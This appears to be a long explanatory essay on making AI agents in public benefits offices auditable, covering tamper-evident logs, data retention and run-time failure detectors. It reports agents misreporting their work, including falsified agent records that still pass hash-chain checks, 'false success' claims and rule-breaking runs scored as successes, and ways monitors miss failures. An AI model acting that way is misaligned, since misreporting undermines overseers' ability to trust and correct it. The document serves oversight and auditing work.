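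In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether such frameworks would work at scale, and that still seems right for the parts designed specifically for agents. But OAuth and short-lived credentials are already in wide use, so an office has no good reason to let its agent log in with a caseworker's password. Suppliers should not ignore the NIST work either, because, as the law firm Pillsbury points out, NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence procurement standards.

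### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Knowing who wrote an entry is of little use if someone can change it afterwards. Entry 2 of the housing trace shows that the office's agent misread a monthly payslip. An administrator with database access could change the stored text from "Pay for the month" to "Pay for the week", and the mistake would look like the employer's.

The standard protection relies on a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 32 bytes in the common SHA-256. The same input always gives the same value, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. In a *hash chain*, each entry stores

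h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

where H is the hash function and h(i−1) is the value stored with the previous entry. So h(2) depends on entry 2 and on h(1), h(3) depends on entry 3 and on h(2), and so on. If the administrator edits entry 2, the stored h(2) no longer fits. If he replaces h(2) as well, h(3) no longer fits, and the mismatch runs on through every later entry.

An administrator who alters an entry in a hash-chained log could also recompute every later hash, which for a benefits office's log would take an ordinary laptop seconds. The chain therefore protects the history only if somebody outside the office holds a copy of a recent hash. If the office sends its latest hash to the national auditor every night, an administrator who rewrites March's entries in May will produce a chain that is internally consistent but does not match the hash the auditor received in March. *aiAuthZ* (2026)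 describes a system for controlling what agents may do that supplies its latest hash on request for this purpose, and states that only such an outside copy exposes a complete rewrite.

The newest entry is also vulnerable because no later entry depends on it yet. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but did not detect either change to the final event.

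A chain is awkward for an individual appeal because checking the tenant's entry against the auditor's value means working through all the entries in between, which concern other people. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The office hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one value, the *root*, remains, and gives the root to the auditor.

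To prove that one record belongs to the tree, the office supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker combines them in order and compares the result with the root. A tree of 2^20 records (about a million) has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the number of records adds one hash. The tenant's lawyer can verify her six entries without seeing anyone else's.

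Merkle trees are an old and reliable technology. Cryptographers were using them for time-stamping in the early 1990s, according to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026). Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps expose fraudulent website certificates, now uses them to protect billions of certificates. *Right to History* (2026) proposes applying the same idea to agents, and cites an earlier design in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3-kilobyte proof.

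Recent proposals for agents have measured the time and storage that recording needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event on simulated workloads, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At six entries a run, the housing office's 50,000 reviews produce 300,000 entries a year. Recording them all with the full system would take about 14 seconds of computing time and 154 megabytes, before counting stored documents. Sealing and signing each batch of 100 events takes longer, about 30 milliseconds, but that is still short compared with a typical call to a language model. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that its hash-chained recording handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, although it took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list.

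Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain so that parties who trust no common institution can still check them. They estimate the cost per 100,000 events at $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They concede that a time-stamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A public body almost always has such an auditor, or a court or national archive, so a blockchain would add little for the housing office.

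### False entries and missing ones

A hash chain protects an entry once it is written, whether or not the entry is true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by giving a coding agent's software a hash chain over its own record, then making it write false records. The software left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

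Records also go wrong without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the software rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs, although each record looked complete.

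Careful reading is also an unreliable way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether records had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the untouched ones. The human panel's majority vote identified 37% of the altered records.

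The successful method compared the agent's own record with a second one that the agent's software could not write to. The second record covered all traffic between the software and the model, the processes the software started and the files it changed. Anything found only in the second record had been omitted from the agent's record, and anything found only in the agent's record had been invented or altered. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so the exact rates may not carry over to benefit reviews, but the reasoning does. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

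Zhao reaches the same conclusion by logic. An agent's log could be identical in two histories, even if in one of them the agent also sent a letter that it did not log. No test that reads only that log can distinguish the two, however strong its hashes and signatures. A single confirmed breach can disprove the claim that a person approved every letter, but proving the claim requires a record, written by someone other than the agent, that would show any letter lacking approval.

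Public bodies are unusually well placed to meet this condition. The housing agent cannot do much without the tax authority, the benefits database and the print service, and each of these can keep its own log. Comparing the print service's log with the agent's trace every night would reveal any letter that was posted but is missing from the trace, or that is in the trace but was never posted. The agent must have no other way to send letters, or the comparison will miss some. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent, everything that computer writes afterwards is suspect. This is another reason to keep the second log elsewhere.

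Even so, all these records could agree in the tenant's case. Entry 2 accurately records a wrong reading, and a hash chain would keep that entry unchanged.

### Personal data in a log that nobody may change

A trace from a benefits case contains details of a person's pay, rent, illnesses, children and separations. European data-protection law requires the office to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The law also gives people a right to deletion, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. An appeal is a reason to keep the trace, because it may hold the best evidence of the agent's mistake.

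If the office deletes entry 2 from a hash chain, the later links fail, and a lawful deletion looks like tampering. The usual solution is to separate content from metadata. The chain covers a short row for each event, with the time, the tool and a hash of the content, while the content is encrypted and stored elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted content once the retention period ends, keeps the row, and adds a new entry that records the redaction. The chain still verifies because it covers only the hash of the original content, not the encrypted text.

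If the trace holds only a payslip's reference number, adding the payslip's hash would reveal whether someone later swapped the document in the case system.

Bindschaedler and colleagues delete records by destroying their encryption keys, which also makes backup copies unreadable. Their design derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. But destroying one event's key doesn't delete the event while the batch key exists, because the office can derive the event's key again. A batch of 100 events may concern a dozen tenants, so erasing one tenant's data would mean re-encrypting the data of the others in the batch. A separate key for each case would suit a benefits office better.

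The remaining hash can also reveal the content it was computed from. If it covers only a monthly wage in whole euros below 10,000, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the content before hashing it prevents this, if the office destroys the number along with the content. Metadata can also reveal personal information. For example, a row showing that the agent queried a disability register about case 4471 discloses something about that person's health. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies European law, because the answer depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone could link the remaining metadata to a person, and the retention policy. In time the office should also delete the old rows and keep only the roots.

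How long to keep the content is harder to decide, because silent failures are discovered late. Keeping everything for years would help the 500 households with wrong decisions, but would also mean storing intimate details about the 49,500 whose decisions were right. Statutes set some of the periods. Within them, a sensible compromise is to delete the full text of the model calls soon after the appeal deadline, but to keep the few values behind the result, such as "1,200, weekly", for as long as the case record. An appeal, a complaint or an inquiry should suspend deletion for every case it might affect.

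Staff who can read traces can also misuse them, for instance to look up a neighbour or a former partner. The system should record who viewed each trace, for which case and why, in a log that the viewers cannot edit, and somebody has to review that log. Traces should not contain working credentials, because an engineer who found one could act as the agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself.

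### When a supplier holds the logs

Many agencies will rent an agent that runs on a supplier's computers. The supplier's system then writes and stores the trace, and perhaps controls the encryption keys, even though the supplier may be to blame for the failure under investigation. Accused sub-postmasters in Britain's Horizon scandal faced this problem because they depended on records held by Fujitsu, the system's supplier. A draft on evidence records for agents, posted with the IETF, notes that an operator can alter the logs it controls and proposes that an independent custodian hold the evidence.

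Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. If a supplier advertises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record the agent does not write. For public services, I would go further and have the supplier copy each entry during the run to storage that the agency controls, because a supplier that provides copies only on request has had time to edit them. If the supplier loses data, the damage can be permanent. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a storage migration destroys an hour of permission records, and an auditor can no longer tell whether anyone had approved an email sent during that hour.

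The contract should also cover what happens when the service ends. European law requires a supplier that processes personal data for a client to delete or return it at that point, as the client chooses. An agency with pending appeals should choose return, with the decryption keys and in a format it can read without the supplier's software, and should test the export before it needs it. A supplier's bankruptcy could interrupt this process, which is another reason to copy entries from the start.

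The company that provides the language model may hold another copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored versions of 708 model calls, and every one matched their outside log byte for byte. The provider's copies are therefore a valuable check, especially on an agency that might rewrite its own logs. But they also give a private company, perhaps in another country, the text of every payslip the agent read. I think an agency that handles benefit files would usually be right to insist that the provider keep nothing, but it would then need another check. The print service could store a hash of each letter, and the tax authority a hash of each reply, which would let an auditor check the agent's record without creating another collection of readable files.

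## Detecting failure while the agent is running

An auditor may compare those hashes months after the letter went out, but a detector has to flag the misread payslip before the agent changes the award. The outcome of the run is still unknown at that point, so the detector can use only the steps completed so far.

### How runs go wrong

In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which systems of several agents fail. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, puts the number of annotated traces behind it at more than 1,600. The 14 failure modes include ignoring instructions, failing to ask when something is unclear, drifting away from the task, stopping too early and approving a wrong result. A single agent can do all of these too. For a benefits office, it helps to sort failures by what they would look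 like in a case:

- Loops: the agent sends the tax authority the same query forty times.
- Cascading tool errors: the tax system is down, the agent treats the error message as a reply, and every later step builds on it.
- Goal drift: the agent is supposed to review one award but starts tidying up the tenant's address history.
- Omitted steps: the agent cuts the award without querying the tax record at all.
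- Invented facts: the tax query returns nothing, and the agent enters an income anyway.
- Corrupted inputs: the agent receives another tenant's payslip, a garbled scan or a plausible but wrong number.

The misread payslip behaves like a corrupted input, since the steps after the misreading are sound.

Omitted steps are very common. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models on 285 tasks governed by written procedures and recorded 10,895 failed checks. In 76% of them, the agent had either omitted a required call or skipped a step that a rule about order depended on. Reviewers can easily overlook a skipped step because it leaves no entry in the trace.

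Failure modes also occur in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents built on three models and found that approving a bad result distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. Even so, with GPT-OSS-120B it occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. A detector that stopped every run where it occurred would therefore stop half of that model's successful runs.

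The evidence needed to stop a run is often already available. It was available in most of the 95 failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), and in the housing case the tax authority's reply provides it.

### Deterministic checks

The simplest detector is an ordinary program with fixed rules. It takes the trace so far, including the tools' results, and returns either a pass or the name of the rule that failed. Dubey tested three such checks. The first recomputes any total the agent states from the tool results, the second confirms that the agent made every call the task requires, and the third compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return. In the housing office, these checks could recalculate the award, confirm that the agent queried the tax record and reject a tax reply that has no year in it. They don't require the right answer in advance, training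 or an alarm threshold.

Dubey's collection holds 2,823 runs in three agent frameworks. Most of the agents used small open models, and some used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one batch of runs, Dubey compared the checks with a statistical monitor. Recomputing totals caught 60% of the failures and raised no false alarms on 63 sound runs. Adding the check for required steps raised detection to 96%. The monitor caught 54% of the failures and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63 sound runs (17%).

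Dubey had written the checks after studying failures in that same batch, which made the checks look more effective than they were. So Dubey froze the code and collected 120 new runs. On these, recomputing totals caught 54% of failures, and adding the check for required steps raised this to 93%. As before, there were no false alarms, this time on 64 sound runs. This is strong evidence, but 64 runs are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6%. At that rate, the housing office's 49,500 sound reviews would produce more than 2,000 needless alarms a year.

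A check can also sit in front of a tool and block a call before it changes anything. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four such gates in front of the tools of a simulated airline service desk. The tools accepted any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbade, such as cancelling an ineligible ticket. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Each gate read the current database record, then either let the call through or returned a reason for refusing it. The gates raised the share of tasks that an agent built on GPT-4o mini completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with fresh random seeds gave almost the same gain. With the newer GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment was not repeated.

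One gate produced nearly all of the gain. All 161 of its interventions were correct, compared with only 5% of another gate's. An agency therefore has to audit each gate separately, because a good average can hide one that mostly blocks sound work. Reddy and colleagues also let a call through whenever a gate's own code crashed. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a benefits office the call should be held until someone has reviewed it.

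Rules like these only work where recorded data can answer the question. A program can check whether a tax query took place, but it can't check whether a tenant's absence from the flat is legally temporary unless somebody has already decided that and entered it.

Rules are also poor at catching failures that nobody anticipated. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed silent failures in a working agent system for eight weeks. Thousands of tests and hundreds of checks stopped 87% of incidents from recurring, but they prevented none of the new kinds of incident. The best detector was a person reading the system's output.

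### Statistical monitors

Developers fit a statistical monitor to sound runs, and it flags any run that departs from their pattern, so it doesn't need a list of rules. Dubey's monitor takes three kinds of measurement at every step: a numerical fingerprint of the text, the model's uncertainty about the words it produced, and facts about the action, such as which tool the agent used and how long it took. A small neural network predicts each step's measurements from the earlier ones. The monitor then rescales the size of the prediction error against the usual errors in sound runs to get a surprise score, z.

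One surprising step proves little, since a slow server can cause it. The monitor therefore adds up the scores with a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

S is the running total, which starts at zero, and t is the step number. The constant k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at each step, so that ordinary scores drain away instead of piling up. Taking the maximum with zero stops a long quiet stretch from building up credit that would mask later trouble. The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 3.5, six steps might go like this:

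| Step | Score z | Calculation | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 4.0 (alarm) |

No score is higher than 1.6, so a rule that flagged only single steps above 2 would not have raised an alarm. CUSUM detects moderately high scores that persist, but with a delay. The trouble begins at step three and the alarm comes at step six, which is the letter in the housing run.

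Dubey's version keeps a separate total for each kind of measurement and compares the largest with the threshold, because averaging would dilute a change that affects only one of them. The threshold is set using sound runs, so that only a share chosen by the operator, perhaps 5%, would set off an alarm. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds, which is fast enough to run the monitor on every case.

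The monitor's success depends heavily on the kind of failure. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, it caught 48% to 100% of loops and 17% to 100% of cascading tool errors, but only 0% to 20% of cases where the agent received the wrong document. It misses most of these cases because it measures how the agent works, and an agent with the wrong document goes on working normally. Dubey added measurements of whether each tool's result fits the query, which raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%. They made no difference where the corruption left the text of the result unchanged.

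A monitor fitted to one model is also almost useless on another. Dubey measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A monitor calibrated on runs by a Qwen model scored 0.527 on runs by a Llama model and raised false alarms on three quarters of the sound ones. After Dubey recalibrated it on sound Llama runs, its AUROC rose to 0.885. Fitting the monitor takes less than two seconds, but collecting runs that somebody has confirmed to be sound takes much longer, and an agency may have to do it again whenever its provider updates the model.

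### Learned predictors

An agency that has kept logs of thousands of finished runs, and knows how each one ended, can train a detector on both failures and successes. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns each step into a short record of the action, tool, arguments, result and status, then converts that record into weighted word counts. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the steps so far, uses these counts to estimate the probability that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps. Training requires only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to label the step where it went wrong.

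The predictor was tested on traces from four benchmarks, covering 17 agents and 39 language models. The alarm threshold was set on separate successful runs so that about 10% of successful runs would cross it. Averaged over the warning periods, the share of failing runs that the predictor caught ranged from 56.1% on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The τ²-Bench result is encouraging for public bodies because that benchmark simulates customer service desks and is the closest of the four to casework. However, the false-alarm rate on τ²-Bench was between 10.8% and 13.1%, above the intended 10% for every warning period.

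Earlier warnings missed more failures. When the network had to predict failure within three steps, it caught 99.7% of failing τ²-Bench runs, but with only about 17% of the run left on average. When it had to predict failure at any later point, it caught 87.8%, with 55% of the run left. In a six-step run, 17% is about one step, so a benefits office would probably prefer to miss more failures and get the warning before the award changes.

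Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, though in different runs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure performance on unseen tasks and agents. Benefit reviews are often similar, so this limitation matters less for routine cases than for a new type of claim in its first months.

A second result from the same study matters more for administrative law. In 21 of the 265 runs that τ²-Bench had scored as successes, the agent broke at least one of five rules for a retail service desk. One of the rules allows refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card. The most common breach was acting on an order whose status no longer permitted the action. To find the breaches, the researchers condensed the predictor's representation of τ²-Bench into a diagram of states and transitions, combined it with the rules, and checked each suspected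 breach against the original trace.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such runs "corrupt successes", using a broader definition that also covers problems such as fabricated messages. It found procedural violations in 27–78% of reported successes, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). These violations may matter more to a benefits office than to a shop, because a court can set aside a benefit decision if the office skipped a required step, even when the amount was correct.

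A predictor trained on outcomes can't learn to flag those 21 runs, because they are labelled "success". The problem would be worse in the housing office, which mostly learns of errors when somebody appeals. If the office counts every unappealed decision as correct, the training data will contain hundreds of misread payslips labelled as successes, and the predictor will learn to pass them.

### A second language model as judge

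The most flexible detector is another language model. It receives the text of the run so far, usually with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict, often with the suspect step and a reason. It can apply rules that exist only in prose, and it needs no training data from the office. However, each verdict requires at least one model call.

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check a run after every step and raise an alarm at the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have allowed the run to succeed. They collected about 2,300 runs in mathematics, programming and open-ended research tasks. They created some of the failures by inserting an error into a sound run and letting the agents continue. In the first stage of training, the model was given pairs of unfinished runs that differed by a single step, and had to let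 one continue and stop the other. In the second stage, it was rewarded for identifying the right step and the right agent.

On held-out runs, the trained model found the exact step where the run went wrong in 59.5% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 2.4% of sound ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger general model without this training, found the step in 54.0% but raised false alarms on 43.2%. False alarms accumulate over the steps of a run, which partly explains the high rate. A judge with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step would wrongly stop about 26% of sound six-step runs (1 − 0.95^6). On a measure that combines missed and misplaced alarms, the trained model scored 77 on mathematics and 79 on programming, but only 49 on open-ended tasks, which casework surely resembles more closely.

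General-purpose judges have often performed worse than expected. Dubey designed a system in which a lightweight monitor would call a judge only for suspicious steps, assuming that the judge would catch 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. When tested on 161 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 54.8% with 5.2% false alarms. At those rates, the system caught only 43% of what a judge at every step had been expected to catch, down from 82% at the assumed rates. The judge recognised all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the runs with corrupted context, which suggests that it would often miss a failure like the one in the payslip example.

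Advani studied *false success*, in which an agent says it has done something but the database shows that it has not. Advani tested five judge models, each with five different prompts, on customer service runs from τ²-Bench. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing messages such as "your refund has been processed".

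The most striking comparison in that study exaggerates the classifier's advantage, though. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found only 13%. But the precision that Advani reports for each method implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. If 45% of runs are failures, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the failures. The classifier still scores higher on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of failures, but by a smaller margin.

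The judges in Advani's study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but when Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge unfinished runs without training it for the task, it ranked the runs no better than chance on one of their four benchmarks.

### The misread payslip under each detector

The deterministic checks that did so well in the experiment would not stop the letter. Recomputing the tenant's yearly income from a weekly wage of 1,200 gives the same 62,400 that the agent used, and the reduced award is correct for that income. The agent made all the required calls, and each reply had the proper form. Dubey also built a check that traces every sum of money in the agent's output to a tool result, or to arithmetic on those results, and 62,400 would pass that too.

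The statistical monitor would very likely pass the run as well, because the agent called the usual tools in the usual order and took the usual time. Dubey states that telemetry cannot reveal a wrong but well-formed number, and that detecting one requires an external reference. A learned predictor would do no better unless its training data included labelled examples of misread payslips. In that case it might associate the word "weekly" with errors, and would then also flag tenants who really are paid weekly.

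A judge is more likely to catch the error, provided that it receives the payslip. A good language model can notice the contradiction between "Pay for the month" and "weekly". Storing only the document's reference number in the trace is better for privacy, but it leaves the judge with nothing to compare the reading with. An office could give the judge access to the document. The judge would preferably be a different model from the agent's, since two copies of the same model may well misread the same layout.

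*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested how much a judge can do without outside evidence. Agents had to count the records in a catalogue that matched several conditions. The researchers introduced faults into the server, for instance making it ignore one of the conditions and return a count that looked normal but was wrong. They also examined 15 public research databases and found that 11 mishandled at least one plausible query mistake without reporting an error. Similarly, a tax system might ignore a misspelled "year" in a query and return all of a tenant's earnings since 2019.

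Without any protection, the agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of the runs with a fault. When a judge could block suspicious results but could see only the reply, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. Wrong answers fell to 6.1% when the judge also received the results of extra queries, which let it check that the records that meet a condition and the records that don't add up to the total. A more capable agent does not solve the problem, because the reply does not contain the information that would expose the fault. Three GPT-5.6 models without protection were wrong 70.2% of the time.

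The income read from the payslip therefore needs to be checked against a figure that does not depend on that reading. The housing office already has one in the tax authority's reply, which shows earnings of 14,100 for last year, less than a quarter of 62,400. A gate in front of the case system could hold any income change that differs from the tax record by more than half. This would take a few lines of code and would stop this run before the agent changed the award or sent the letter.

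Choosing the limit is harder than writing the code because the tax record describes last year's income. A tenant who has since moved from part-time to full-time work would trigger the gate even if the agent read the payslip correctly. A limit loose enough to let that tenant through would miss an error that changes the income by a tenth. Many payslips also print a running total for the tax year, which is more current and allows a tighter limit. For example, a total of 3,600 after three months is consistent with a wage of 1,200 a month but not 1,200 a week.

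References can also be wrong. If the employer reported the wrong wage to the tax authority, the payslip and the tax record may agree on a false figure. Dip and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limit, since it cannot detect a fault when all its checks still pass.

### Sending the agent back to try again

Once a check has stopped a run, the agent may be able to correct itself. Dubey took 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer and restarted each from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Retrying alone fixed 16% of them, which shows how much of the improvement is due to luck. When the agent was also told which check had failed, but given no figures, it fixed 45%.

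Surprisingly, the agent did no better with more information. When Dubey gave it the check's findings with the figures, it fixed 36%, even though 26 of the 55 messages contained the correct total. Only the 45% result is statistically significant after accounting for the five variants Dubey tried. The method behind that result raised the share of correct answers across all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It required about one extra model call per run and did not make any correct answers wrong.

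A retry helps when the agent made a slip and its tools work. In a smaller experiment, Dubey found that retrying did not help with loops or cascading tool errors, because a broken tool returns the same bad result the second time. In the payslip case, if the agent learned that the income did not match the tax record, it might reread the document and find the word "month". If the layout is confusing, it might repeat the mistake, and a person should then take over.

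Returning to an earlier step undoes only the agent's own work. It does not recall a posted letter or a completed payment, so the check has to come before the agent sends either one. An agency should also keep the abandoned attempt in the trace. Otherwise the record would show the correct reading but not the agent's earlier mistake.

### How far the results carry over to casework

Benchmark runs fail far more often than an office could tolerate. In Dubey's repair experiment, nearly half the runs were wrong at the start, compared with one in a hundred decisions at the housing office. The table shows what the measured rates would produce if they applied unchanged to the office's 500 wrong decisions and 49,500 sound ones.

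| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong decisions caught | Sound reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals (Dubey) | 60% | 0 of 63 | 300 | None, but possibly over 2,000 |
| Statistical monitor (Dubey) | 54% | 11 of 63 | 270 | About 8,600 |
| Learned predictor on τ²-Bench (Huang and colleagues) | 93.0% | 11.7% | 465 | About 5,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge (Dubey) | 54.8% | 5.2% | 274 | About 2,600 |

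The learned predictor catches the most errors, but if one run in a hundred fails, only about 7% of its alarms would be justified, and somebody has to deal with the rest. Its false-alarm rate would be tolerable if half of all runs failed, but when failures are this rare, it matters more than the detection rate.

Even these figures are probably too favourable for a benefits office. The experiments contain many loops, broken tools and arithmetic slips, and several of the agents used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Current models make fewer such errors, so a larger share of their failures will be plausible misreadings, which are the hardest to detect. Recomputing totals caught all 36 arithmetic errors in Dubey's second batch, but it would catch none of the 500 wrong decisions if they all came from misread documents.

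An agency therefore has to measure detection rates on its own cases, but labelled failures are scarce. The AUROC of Advani's classifier fell to about 0.69 when it was moved between airline and retail service desks, and recovered to 0.79–0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. The housing office would have to recheck about 5,000 randomly selected cases to find 50 wrong decisions.

Planting errors, as Zhang and colleagues did for their training data, would be quicker. The office could copy a few hundred closed cases into a test system and change a monthly wage to a weekly one, swap two tenants' payslips or remove the tax query. It would then know how many errors of each kind its detectors catch, and it could repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. Staff can plant only the errors they can imagine, so the office would still need to recheck some cases at random.

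Deterministic checks are likely to carry over best. Dubey's checks worked without adjustment on a different family of models, catching all 110 failures and raising no false alarms on 10 sound runs. Their rules depend on the task rather than on how a particular model behaves, and in a benefits office statute largely defines the task. They are also the easiest to explain to a tribunal, since "the new income was four times the figure in the tax record" is a reason a tenant can understand and dispute. An office should start with these checks, add comparisons with outside records where it has the data, and use a judge for questions that no rule can settle. A statistical monitor is worth adding to detect loops and broken tools if staff can keep it calibrated.

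## From an alarm to a safe response

An alarm helps the tenant only if a person or another program acts on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the study of 95 failed runs, an agent, a tool or a checking program flagged a fault in 29 of the runs (31%). The usual response was to retry or make a new plan. Four responses removed part of the fault, but none removed all of it.

The runs came from two public collections and covered six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions and programming. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form covering where the fault entered, how it spread, whether anything in the run contradicted it, who noticed and what they did. Every step named on the form had to match one that a reader could look up.

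The typical new plan changed the agent's next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so a loop came back in a different form. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. Similarly, the housing agent has to discard its reading of the payslip, because if it recalculates the award with the same income of 62,400, it will cut the benefit again.

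The zero is less striking than it looks, because a fault that the agents had noticed and fully repaired could not qualify. The sample contains only runs that failed, and the form's main entry was the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. The researchers did see agents repair other errors along the way. The study is therefore good evidence of how responses go wrong, but not of how often. It also has no second set of human annotations to compare with Claude's. In 59% of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the error that human annotators had called decisive. The runs took place in test environments with no officials, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a caseworker receives the alarm.

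### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose a national benefits agency handles 10,000 cases a day with agents, and 2% of the runs fail. Its detector has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is within the range of the experimental results. It flags 120 of the 200 failing runs and 980 of the 9,800 sound ones. Staff receive 1,100 alarms, of which 11% are real, and 80 failures pass without an alarm. If a caseworker needs 12 minutes for each alarm, the reviews take 220 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 29 people on seven-and-a-half-hour days.

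| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 120 | 980 | 11% | 220 hours |
| Detection rate raised to 90% | 180 | 980 | 16% | 232 hours |
| False-alarm rate cut to 1% | 120 | 98 | 55% | 44 hours |

Before buying a detector, the agency would want to know its false-alarm rate accurately, and small tests can't establish that. Dubey's test produced no false alarms in 63 sound runs, which rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 4.6%. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^63, which equals 0.05 when p is about 4.6%. At that rate, the agency would still get about 450 false alarms a day. A detector with a true rate of 1% would have a better than even chance of raising no false alarms in 63 runs.

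If a detector raises no false alarms in a test, dividing 3 by the number of sound runs gives an approximate upper limit on its false alarm rate. Dubey's check on the form of tool results raised none on 1,825 sound runs, so its upper limit is about 0.16%, or 16 false alarms a day. To get below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 sound runs without a false alarm. It could collect those in a morning by letting the detector run silently on live cases, and staff would need to examine only the cases it flagged. The result would hold only for cases like the ones in the test, so a change in the benefit rules would be a reason to repeat the test.

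Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has received more alerts about Carer's Allowance than it could examine. The benefit goes to people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week and earn less than a set limit. Data from the tax authority trigger an alert when a carer starts to receive pay or appears to earn too much. In 2022–23 the department investigated 50,000 alerts, 47% of those available, according to the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024). It found or prevented an overpayment in 25% of the alerts it investigated. These alerts came from conventional data matching, and a far larger share were real than in the example above.

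An unexamined alert could let a large debt build up, because a carer who earns a penny over the weekly limit loses the whole week's allowance. The department deleted an alert after 187 days if nobody had acted on it. A new alert for the same person restarted the 187 days, and Sayce (2025) heard of one that had waited more than five years (*Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*). When a caseworker opened an alert, the check could go back to 2019. More than 300 carers learned in 2023–24 that they owed over £10,000.

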